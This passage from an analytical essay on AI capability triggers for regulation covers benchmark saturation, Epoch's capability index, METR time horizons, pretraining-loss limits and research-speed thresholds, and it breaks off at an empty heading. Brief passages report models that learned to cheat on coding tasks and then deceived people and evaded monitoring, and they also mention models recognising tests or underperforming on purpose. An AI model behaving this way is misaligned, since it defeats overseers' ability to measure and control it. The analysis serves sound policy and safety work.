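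OpenAI eventually reached a similar conclusion about SWE-Bench Pro. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken and withdraws the company's recommendation. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that one hidden test required two spaces where the instructions asked for one. The best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of these have tests so loose that incomplete work can pass, so a score can be too high or too low. OpenAI named no successor and asked for new benchmarks written for the purpose by experienced developers. A law that had named SWE-Bench Pro in the spring would have depended on a benchmark that its most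 prominent supporter no longer recommends.

### Repair or retire

Repairing a benchmark changes what its scores mean. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reports that the average success rate on one Terminal-Bench task rose from 5.0% to 69.2% after a round of repairs. On another task it fell from 53.3% to 36.7%, because the old grader was missing its reference answer and accepted wrong results. Anyone who repairs a benchmark used by a trigger has to rerun the earlier models and set a new threshold. If that costs more than building a new test, or the old models are no longer available, it is better to retire the benchmark, and the rule needs to state what applies in the meantime.

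| Symptom | Likely cause | Repair or retire |
|---|---|---|
| Top scores are within sampling error of the ceiling, and the remaining failures are real mistakes | Models have nearly mastered the task | Retire it for high thresholds; it can still serve as a cheap first screen |
| Strong models keep failing the same questions | Wrong answer keys or overly strict graders | Repair, then reset the threshold |
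| Leading models are tied well below the ceiling | Too few questions, or pass/fail grading that hides differences | Repair with more questions or graded credit |
| Scores fall sharply on new or altered questions | Leaked questions or training toward the test | Replace the questions; retire the test if the new ones soon show the same drop |
| Scores keep rising as testers allow more time or better tools | Weak elicitation | Keep the benchmark and repeat the test |
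| Experts find that high-scoring models can't do the real task | The benchmark measures a different ability | Retire it for this trigger |

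## Measures without a fixed top score: composite indexes and task length

When a benchmark is retired, any trigger tied to it needs a new measure, and another benchmark will probably saturate too. According to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. Composite indexes, which combine many benchmarks into one scale, and time horizons, which express ability as a length of task, have no fixed top score. Both are based on tasks that models attempt, unlike pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text.

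### The formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's composite, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), borrows from item response theory, which test designers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. The formula is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

P(correct) is the expected share of a benchmark's questions that a model gets right. θ (theta) is the model's ability, and b is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. The slope, a, determines how sharply the score rises as ability passes difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%.

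With a slope of 1, a model that starts at θ = b and gains one unit of ability goes from 50% to 73% correct. The same gain takes a model that starts four units above b only from 98.2% to 99.3%. On a test of 200 questions, the first gain adds about 46 correct answers and the second adds about two, which is within sampling error. A saturated benchmark therefore hides progress that would be obvious on a harder one.

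Slopes differ considerably between benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two that are equally difficult. A model has to gain about 35 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, which has a shallow slope, but only about 13 to do so on ARC-AGI, which has a steep one. The steeper benchmark is better at separating models close to its difficulty, but it saturates sooner.

The units of Epoch AI's composite index are arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the scale has no maximum. A score of 155 can be interpreted only by its distance from other models' scores.

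### Why the scale can outlive each test

The index can keep rising because models that have been scored on both an old test and a new one put the two tests on the same scale. Suppose both tests have a slope of 1, and a model scores 88% on the old test and 27% on the new one. By the formula, its ability is two units above the old test's difficulty and one unit below the new test's, so the new test is three units harder. A year later, a stronger model is scored only on the new test and gets 95%. Its ability is therefore about 2.9 units above the new test's difficulty and 5.9 above the old test's. It would have scored about 99.7% on the old test. The old test can no longer separate strong models, but its past results are still used to place the new test on the scale, and the new test can later be used to place a third.

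Epoch AI does this for all models and benchmarks at once. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The scores covered only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, but they were enough to place every model on one scale. Although the calculation used no release dates, the estimated ability of the leading models rose in a roughly straight line over time.

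### What can break an index

An index can be wrong when too few models link its tests. In the example, only one model took both tests. If leaked questions had raised that model's score on the old test from 73% to 88%, the index would place it one unit too high, along with every later model that took only the new test. Anthropic built an internal version of Epoch AI's index from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them its own. Its scores aren't comparable with the public index because too little data connects the internal benchmarks with the public ones.

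A trigger that relies on an index should therefore require a minimum overlap. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), a study of AI prices, offers a template for such a rule. It admits a benchmark only if it has at least ten scores on each side of 1 July 2024 and the later models' scores still have a standard deviation of at least 0.10, or ten percentage points.

The weights can also shift. Ho and colleagues note that if someone splits a benchmark into two similar halves, it counts almost twice as much in their method, although the questions are the same. Larger revisions can move every score. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) examined another composite, from the company Artificial Analysis. Since 2024 that index has had three named versions, and the company has changed its basis at least five more times without changing the name. For the same models, the median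 ratio of new to old scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.88 across changes. If a law had set a threshold of 60 on the old basis, a model exactly at the threshold might have dropped to between 34 and 53 after a change.

ECI has a milder form of this problem. Epoch AI recalculates all scores together when it adds data, so a model's score may move slightly even if nobody has retested it. A model could score 159.8 in March and 160.3 in June, and people would then dispute whether it had triggered a rule with a threshold of 160. The rule should specify which edition of the index counts. Setting the threshold as a distance from a reference model's score, with both scores taken from the same edition, is safer still because a uniform shift in scores then cancels out.

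The most serious weakness of a composite index in a safety rule is that a single score can hide a dangerous narrow skill. In a simple average of ten tests, a model that improves from 30% to 80% on the biology test alone gains five points, the same as a model that improves by five points on every test. *AI Cartography* (2026) proves that models with different skills can have identical totals. ECI weights its benchmarks differently from a simple average, but Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may still get low scores despite being very capable in their field.

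Epoch AI's separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cyber skills reduce the problem in those fields. A drafter who builds a new composite for another danger should check that models scoring higher on one of its tests tend to score higher on the others. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) combined three tests of when models refuse requests, and found that the average correlation between them was −0.18. Models that did better on two of the tests tended to do worse on the third. Reversing the third test's scores improved the composite more than any of the more sophisticated methods of choosing questions.

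### How METR measures task length

An ECI score has no meaning outside the index, while METR's time horizon is measured in hours and minutes of human work. METR introduced the measure in March 2025. The second version of its task collection has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

METR first pays skilled professionals to do the tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports about four human attempts for a typical task. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human times and used an expert's estimate instead.

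METR then runs the AI model six times on each task, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. Finally it fits a curve that gives the probability of success, p, for a task that takes a person time t:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t).

This is the same S-shaped curve as in ECI, with human time in place of difficulty. A stronger model has a higher α, and β determines how much the odds of success fall each time the task doubles in length. At 50% success the left side is zero, so log₂(t) = α/β. At 80% the left side is about 1.39, so log₂(t) = (α − 1.39)/β. With t in minutes, α = 4.2 and β = 0.6, the 50% horizon is 128 minutes and the 80% horizon is about 26 minutes. Anyone writing a trigger has to state which horizon it uses, because the two differ by a factor of five in this example.

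A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works. The AI is usually several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes. Its chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

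### Where the tasks ran out, and the November 2026 update

A time horizon has no upper limit in principle, but METR can measure it only with long enough tasks. In early March 2026, after correcting a mistake in its analysis, METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of more than three and a half doublings. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the task collection was nearly saturated, with few very long tasks, and that METR had more often had to guess how long those took people. By May METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The 18-hour threshold worked out earlier for a feared level of 40 hours would have been just too high to measure reliably.

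A time-horizon result is also easier to game when it depends on few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks in the range of task lengths that mattered most for the leading models at the time. One or two extra successes, gained by training on similar problems, would noticeably lengthen a model's time horizon.

Adding longer tasks is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, an essay on LessWrong, estimates that getting two people to attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars, excluding the cost of writing the tasks.

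METR updated its measurements on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the abilities relevant to AI research as improving fast and "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but the models did worse where the work needed judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

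The new tasks extend the scale but make its measurements less certain. METR had to estimate how long people would take to complete the longest ones, and open-ended work needs human graders, who can disagree. A trigger that uses such tasks should specify who grades them and how many graders must agree.

### How long a fixed threshold lasts

*METR time horizons now 10x/year* puts recent growth at tenfold a year, or a doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, models would reach a threshold set at four times today's horizon in two doublings, or about seven months. In general, the wait is the doubling time multiplied by log₂ of the multiple. The table also shows the 129-day (about 4.2-month) doubling time used earlier and METR's original estimate of seven months.

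| Threshold as a multiple of today's horizon | Months until reached, doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 4.2 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.6 | 4.2 | 7 |
| 4 | 7.2 | 8.4 | 14 |
| 16 | 14.4 | 16.8 | 28 |
| 100 | 24 | 28 | 47 |

If a law takes two years to pass, its threshold has to be about 100 times the leading models' current time horizon to still be ahead of them when the law takes effect. Opus 4.6 has a horizon of 12 hours, so the threshold would be 1,200 hours, or 30 working weeks. Nobody has a set of tasks that long with recorded human completion times, so legislators would be setting a threshold that no one could measure yet.

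Even people close to the data have underestimated progress. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. By early March, the estimate for Opus 4.6 was already half that, and she called her software forecasts "much too conservative".

The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to include uncertainty in the time people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, which would change the seven-month wait by about three weeks. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3, or about four months of progress at the current pace.

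If the threshold is 40 hours, an error of this kind means that a model measured at the threshold might really be at 17 hours or at 92. The error matters much less if the threshold is four times the horizon of a reference model, because the same error affects both models. Here too, the measure is better for comparing models than for determining an absolute level.

Equal multiples of task length may still not be equally hard to achieve. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI, so going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with each doubling of human time. That is reassuring for thresholds of several hours, although there is the least evidence for the longest tasks.

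### The gap between benchmark tasks and real work

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that the benchmark trend greatly overstates what AI can do in practice. The evidence comes from Google and from *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI's report on how coding agents affect its research. Naam converted models' ECI scores into the time horizons that METR's trend would imply. At 80% success, these were 33 times as long as the same models' horizons on real work inside OpenAI, and 41 times as long as those inside Google. For the strongest models on 1 September, the trend implied a horizon of 26.7 hours, compared with about 12 minutes on real work at OpenAI (a 133-fold difference) and about 9 minutes at Google (177-fold).

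The gap looks smaller at a lower success rate. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. If both figures describe the same kind of work, the 50% horizon is probably around two hours, ten times the 80% horizon. Agents often finish long tasks but also fail at many short ones.

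Some of those failures may have little to do with ability. Naam answers the criticism that some real tasks are impossible. If nobody could do 15% of the delegated tasks, an agent would have to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, which could reduce its 80% horizon to minutes. Another criticism is that ECI may be a poor basis for the comparison. Ho and colleagues found that the index explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of time horizons, but they tested this in 2025, when horizons were much shorter. The benchmark side of Naam's comparison is therefore an extrapolation into a range where METR no longer trusted its own measurements.

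METR's own caveats support much of the argument. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria that software can check, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that are harder to score. The professionals it timed lacked the background knowledge of someone already on the project, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire. Models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when software ran automatic checks. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that in the original study no model succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messiest half of the tasks.

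OpenAI has described the same agents much more favourably. In September it announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern" able to do well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with a 12-minute horizon at 80% success, because an agent can complete some tasks that would take a person days without reliably completing ordinary ones. OpenAI's claim is also limited to "well-defined" tasks, which excludes much of the work that agents do worst.

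For a trigger, the growth of the gap between benchmark and real-work horizons matters more than its size. If real-work horizons were always a fortieth of benchmark horizons, a drafter could multiply the threshold by 40. But Naam reports that OpenAI's 80% horizon on real work grew far more slowly than the benchmark trend from June to October, so any fixed conversion would soon be wrong.

### Which triggers each measure can support

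A composite index works well as the easily measured indicator that triggers a full set of dangerous-capability tests. For instance, a rule could require the full tests for any model whose 90% credible interval, as published by Epoch AI, extends more than five ECI points above the score of the last fully tested model. When Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. Withholding results would usually widen a model's interval, making it more likely to trigger the tests. A model with too few results for a score should go straight to the full tests.

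An index shouldn't be used to decide whether a model is dangerous in biology or any other single field. It also isn't reliable enough to establish by itself that AI progress has sped up, although METR's study of research speed at Anthropic used an internal version of ECI, as Cotra (2026) describes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Ho and colleagues tested an alarm for such speedups on simulated data. It usually caught a doubling of the pace within two to three months, but it also went off in 38% of the simulations in which nothing had changed. If the pace doubled in one period out of ten and the alarm never missed it, fewer than a quarter of alarms would be correct. Using the same method on historical data, they found that progress had become 1.95 times as fast in 2024, just below the threshold of 2. The alarm's error rate supports little more than the use Ho and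 colleagues recommend, which is to flag cases for investigation.

The time horizon suits events that involve long, independent work on a computer, such as cyber attacks or automated AI research. The success rate should depend on the event. The 50% horizon is reasonable for cyber attacks because an attacker can often try again. Retrying doesn't always help, though, since GPT-5 failed every attempt at a third of the tasks near its horizon. A rule about replacing researchers should use the 80% horizon, because an employer needs dependable work.

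Because METR's tasks are cleaner than most real work, a short horizon is fairly good evidence that a model can't yet do a researcher's job, provided the testers made a serious effort and the model didn't deliberately underperform. A long horizon is much weaker evidence that the model can do the job. A long horizon can therefore be grounds for a review, and a short one can help exempt a model from review, but a pause also needs evidence from real work.

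Requiring a composite index and a task-length measure to agree would add less assurance than it seems to, because the two are correlated and both rely heavily on tasks with easily checked answers. *General capability and capabilities generally*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that a shared measurement flaw could explain the acceleration both showed in 2024. A drafter who wants independent confirmation before ordering a pause should look for evidence that doesn't come from a benchmark.

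## Pretraining loss as a limit

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns from a very large collection of text. Measuring it doesn't require a benchmark. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed using pretraining loss to limit how far AI companies develop their models.

### How log-perplexity works

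The usual form of pretraining loss is log-perplexity. A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Testers give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". They do this for each token in a held-out text, which is one the model hasn't trained on, and average the negative logarithms:

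log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N).

N is the number of tokens, and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. If a model gives three such tokens probabilities of 90%, 50% and 10%, they contribute 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30, and the loss is their average, 1.03.

A model can't score above 100% on a test. Log-perplexity also has a limit, zero, but a model could reach it only by predicting every token with certainty, which is impossible for ordinary text because writers make choices nobody can foresee. If a programmer is equally likely to call a variable "total" or "sum", the best possible model gives each name 50%, and its loss on that token is 0.69. The average of this unavoidable loss over a whole text is the lowest log-perplexity any model can reach.

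Nobody knows the floor, the lowest loss any model could reach, so it is hard to judge the size of an improvement. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove more than a third of a model's avoidable loss if the floor were 0.60, but only about an eighth if it were 0.30. A limit set below the floor would never take effect.

### Pachocki's proposal

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki (2026) argues that most modern AI methods use an intelligence that comes from learning to predict text. A good predictor is also a good compressor, because it can store likely text in less space. He therefore considers the pace of progress in compression central to understanding advances in AI, and wants developers to use perplexity to compare models and set shared safety standards.

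*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki's proposal for "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Further limits would follow the first. OpenAI employees said that this was not yet a specific proposal.

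Pachocki also published figures for OpenAI's own models, which overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) summarises. The table's last column converts each figure into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gave to the correct token.

| Model or forecast | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
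| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | about 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% |

Pachocki writes that he doesn't know what the next abilities will be and that developers may not be testing for them. This is a reason to set a general limit, because tests for specific dangers can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

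*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four weaknesses of a limit on pretraining loss. Companies' figures are hard to compare, loss isn't tied to evaluations that people can act on, it leaves out advances made after pretraining, and the lowest possible loss is unknown. The second weakness matters most for choosing a response. A company can't tell from a loss of 0.70 whether to prepare for cyber attacks or for people getting help with biological weapons. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

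### The faster fall since early 2026

METR analysed OpenAI's figures two days later. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) describes data on 13 models, all measured on the same held-out text from OpenAI's own code. Two straight lines fitted to the data show log-perplexity falling by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

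How long a limit would last depends on which pace continues. A company would go from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months at the faster pace and in about two years and nine months at the slower one.

One explanation for the fall is that OpenAI was catching up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the accumulated research and used computing power it already had. The fall would slow once the backlog ran out. gw regards this as the default explanation and criticises METR for leaving it out.

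The change might also be partly an artefact of the measurement, as the philosopher Toby Ord suspects. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits the held-out text is small. Because the text is code, newer models could have an advantage if companies train them on more code. Ivanov checked this in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, using models whose weights are public. Measuring their loss on code, web text or a mixture of other material made little difference. This weakens the objection but doesn't settle it for OpenAI's models.

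Capability indexes don't show the same break. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), from the Swedish news site Techkoll, reports a possible explanation that METR published on 5 December. Models may differ in how well they use multiple output tokens, which matters when a model works through a problem but not when it predicts one token at a time. METR presents this as a hypothesis in a research note that has had less review than its usual reports. If the indexes are right, drafters shouldn't assume that a sevenfold change in how fast loss falls means a sevenfold change in how fast abilities grow.

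### What loss leaves out

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomes the proposal and publishes Anthropic's own loss curve, which also falls over time. He calls loss "an excellent research tool" because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Loss is also useful as a limit because a company can calculate it during training and stop before the model is finished.

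Kaplan's main objection is that pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models skills such as solving science problems and writing code. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the clearest example. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

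More of these figures appear in a Chinese commentary, *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* by 极客慢生活 (2026). The scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902 to 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule requiring a review of any model with a loss below 0.88 would have covered GPT-4.5 but not o3, which scored 12 points higher on the index. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost equal losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 140.

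According to Lorica, Anthropic warns that a limit on loss would give companies a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. The Chinese commentary describes Anthropic research from November 2025 in which models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to deceive people and evade monitoring. A company that relied more on reinforcement learning to stay within a loss limit might therefore end up with a model that is harder to control. Anthropic also warns that companies could find better training methods while the limit is in force and have them ready when it is lifted.

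The commentary reports that Kaplan therefore wants a pacing system to use several measures, including a model's overall capability after all its training and its tendency to evade monitoring. A capability score would catch a model like o3, but evasion is harder to measure because models can recognise tests.

Ignoring pretraining would be just as risky. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) observed that planned AI laws were largely based on the assumption that more capable AI would come from larger-scale pretraining, even as evidence grew that pretraining was reaching its limits and companies were turning to reasoning methods. He described the assumption correctly, and OpenAI's figures for 2023 to 2025 fit his account. But a law written at that time to track only reasoning methods would not have measured the fall in pretraining loss that began a year later.

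### How much ability can grow at a fixed loss

Ivanov estimated how much a cap on loss would slow progress. He fitted a formula to data from 19 reasoning models with public weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. The formula predicts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from its pretraining loss and release date. The effect of the release date shows how much scores rise over time when loss stays the same.

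Scores rose by 6.9 points a year at a fixed loss, compared with 13.3 for the best models with public weights, a ratio of 52% (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If this ratio held for all companies, a cap on loss could at most halve the pace of progress. A five-point gain, for example, would take nearly nine months instead of four and a half.

Ivanov says it is "far from given" that the result carries over to the closed models of the leading companies. It may also not hold under a cap, because companies would move staff and computing power from pretraining to the later stages, and ability at a fixed loss would probably grow faster. The estimate covers only reasoning models, so it leaves out the jump in ability when companies first introduced them. GPT-4o and o3 came out less than a year apart and are 22 points apart on Anthropic's index at almost the same loss. That index uses a different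 scale from Ivanov's, but the gap suggests that one new training method can raise ability faster than an average taken over 18 months would predict.

### Gaming and unused research

Larsen and colleagues at the forecasting group AI Futures Project assess a simple version of the proposal, in which companies train no model with a lower loss for at least the next few months. They think it would be good, but not as good as other ways of slowing AI development.

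One of their concerns is that a company under a loss limit could game it by making its model look worse at prediction than it is. A model could be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z, but if it gave Z a probability of zero, its loss on any text containing that letter would be infinite. That trick would be obvious, but a milder one could work. Suppose a model has a true loss of 0.69, and its developer trains it to give a common punctuation mark a thousandth of the proper probability. If the mark makes up one token in a hundred, the average loss rises by 0.01 × ln(1000), about 0.07. The model then scores 0.76, the same as the model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics, although its true loss is within the range that worries Pachocki.

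An auditor who could see the loss for each token would find this quickly, because almost all the damage is on one mark. Larsen and colleagues raise less clear cases, in which a company trains its model to predict several tokens at once or uses data that worsens its predictions of ordinary text in a way that is hard to undo. They want auditors to review the training methods and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out hidden abilities. They still consider loss harder to game than a promise to write an acceptable safety case.

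Their other main concern is that research would continue while the limit holds. Companies would accumulate better training methods without using them, and someone could steal these methods, or a company could apply them all at once when the limit ended. If gw is right about OpenAI, the fall in loss since February shows how fast such a backlog can take effect, although no rule caused OpenAI's backlog. Larsen and colleagues would also like to limit research on pretraining methods, but that limit would be harder to enforce because a new idea is easier to hide than a large training run.

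They support the limit anyway. A backlog does more harm than good only if the later rush outweighs the time gained, and developers might lift the limit gradually or keep it in place. Most other ways of slowing development also create a backlog. They accept that further training might already be enough to turn today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher, but they see this as a reason to add other limits to the one on loss.

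That reasoning is sound as long as the loss limit doesn't replace a better policy. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that limits on computing power, or delays before companies may use new models, would work better. He also doubts that anyone will soon find strong evidence that it is safe to resume. If a limit lasts until a milestone is reached, the milestone needs to be defined in a way that outsiders can check. Otherwise, the company that most wants to continue will have a strong reason to decide that it has reached it.

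### Who would hold the test text

OpenAI's code can't serve as the common text because OpenAI may have trained its models on similar code, which would make other companies' models look weaker by comparison. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily put together a common text. Their support for the limit assumes that a third party would judge compliance, but Pachocki doesn't name one.

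Testing models on the same text doesn't make their average losses per token comparable, because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models give a passage the same total probability. One divides the passage into 1,300 tokens and has an average loss of 0.76, while the other divides it into 1,600 tokens and has an average loss of 0.62. The second model seems much closer to the limit, although it predicts the passage no better. Davidmanheim says Anthropic would have this disadvantage because it uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters, which is the same for everyone, solves the problem, and Ivanov made a similar correction. The published OpenAI figures can't be reused unchanged as thresholds on the corrected scale.

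The companies being measured shouldn't see the text in advance, because a developer that had seen it could train a model to do badly on it. But an outsider needs access to the model's probabilities, and companies won't want to hand over an unreleased model. Evaluators embedded in a company could solve both problems by bringing the text with them and running the model on it using the company's computers. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators.

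The text should also be newer than the model's training data, so the holder would have to replace it regularly. Ivanov used only material written after all his models' training data ended, and he didn't publish it for copyright reasons. A permanent holder would have to get permission to use its texts or pay people to write them. A new text may also be easier or harder to predict than the last one, so the holder should run an older reference model on each new text and set the limit a given amount below that model's loss. A government institute or an independent testing organisation could do this work, as long as the companies under the limit didn't control its funding.

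### What a loss threshold could set off

Loss is most useful as an early warning, because a company knows a model's loss before it begins reinforcement learning. If the loss falls below a threshold, a law or policy could require the company to move the model to more secure systems and bring in outside evaluators before that stage starts, and later to run a full set of capability tests on the finished model. These steps are useful even if nobody knows which new abilities a lower loss will bring, and they do little harm if it brings none.

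A high loss should never exempt a model from tests, because o3 would have qualified for that exemption. A low loss is also not enough to show that a model is dangerous. Veličković (2026) presents evidence against blindly trusting perplexity even for choosing between models, which is a less demanding use than deciding whether to stop a company's work. A drafter who uses loss to support a pause should also require evidence from the finished model, such as an expert assessment of its skill at cyber attacks.

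The tests for a review should start when either pretraining loss or a measure taken after all training, such as a composite index, crosses its threshold. This rule could have triggered reviews of both GPT-4.5 and o3. If the rule required both conditions, a company could avoid a review by holding its loss steady and making all its progress through reinforcement learning.

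## Triggers based on what AI does outside tests

A trigger can use AI's effects on the world, such as how fast a company's research moves, how much a model helps people in a controlled trial, or what models have already done to real computer systems. Pretraining loss and benchmark scores, by contrast, describe a model working alone on material chosen in advance. Observations of real effects don't depend on a fixed set of questions, but they can arrive late, and people can dispute what caused them.

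### Anthropic's research-speed threshold

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy has a threshold for automated research and development in several fields. For now, Anthropic assesses only AI research, partly because faster AI research could very quickly lead to every other danger the policy covers. A company can meet the threshold in two ways.

The first is to have models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. If the staff cost $100 million a year, AI that did all their work for $500 million a year would qualify. This is a high bar because the models must be able to do every kind of work the staff do. Choosing a new research direction may be something they can't do. As Newsroom America explains, reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. AI could therefore speed up research a great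 deal before it could replace everyone.

The second way is meant to catch that case. Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at double the baseline rate. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, explains a substantial part of the doubling, and that the trend, if it continues, will lead to even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate means making two years of normal progress in one year. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, for a combined 9-fold gain. A company at double speed would therefore gain about 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year, rather than 18-fold.

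Anthropic compares the current pace with two baselines: the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three model generations. Requiring three generations prevents one unusually good model from setting the baseline. If progress averaged 12 points a year on some index but reached 15 over the best three generations, the threshold, at twice the baseline, would be 30 points a year instead of 24. Someone still has to decide when AI's help became significant. If the baseline period already includes such help, the baseline is too fast and the trigger fires late.

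### Why doubled progress takes much more than doubled productivity

Anthropic warns that doubling progress isn't the same as doubling researchers' productivity. In its example, computing power and algorithms each normally improve threefold a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the pace of progress would mean an 81-fold gain in one year. If computing power still only triples, algorithms have to improve 27-fold, which would normally take three years. Cotra arrives at a similar figure, 2.5 to 3 times the normal pace, and uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.

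Finding better algorithms takes researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In Cotra's simple model, the pace of discovery is proportional to the square root of the product of the two, so a company would need 4 to 9 times as much research work to speed up discovery by 2 to 3 times with the same computing power. Cotra raises this to perhaps 10 times, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner.

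Under the same model, doubling the amount of research work would speed up discovery by about 41% and overall progress by only about 21%. A trigger set at doubled productivity would be much more sensitive than Anthropic's.

However, productivity is hard to measure. Anthropic employees have informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times, which is close to Cotra's estimate but only weakly supports it. METR (2026) discounted Anthropic's earlier staff survey partly because it is hard to get calibrated answers to such questions.

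### METR's assessment of Anthropic

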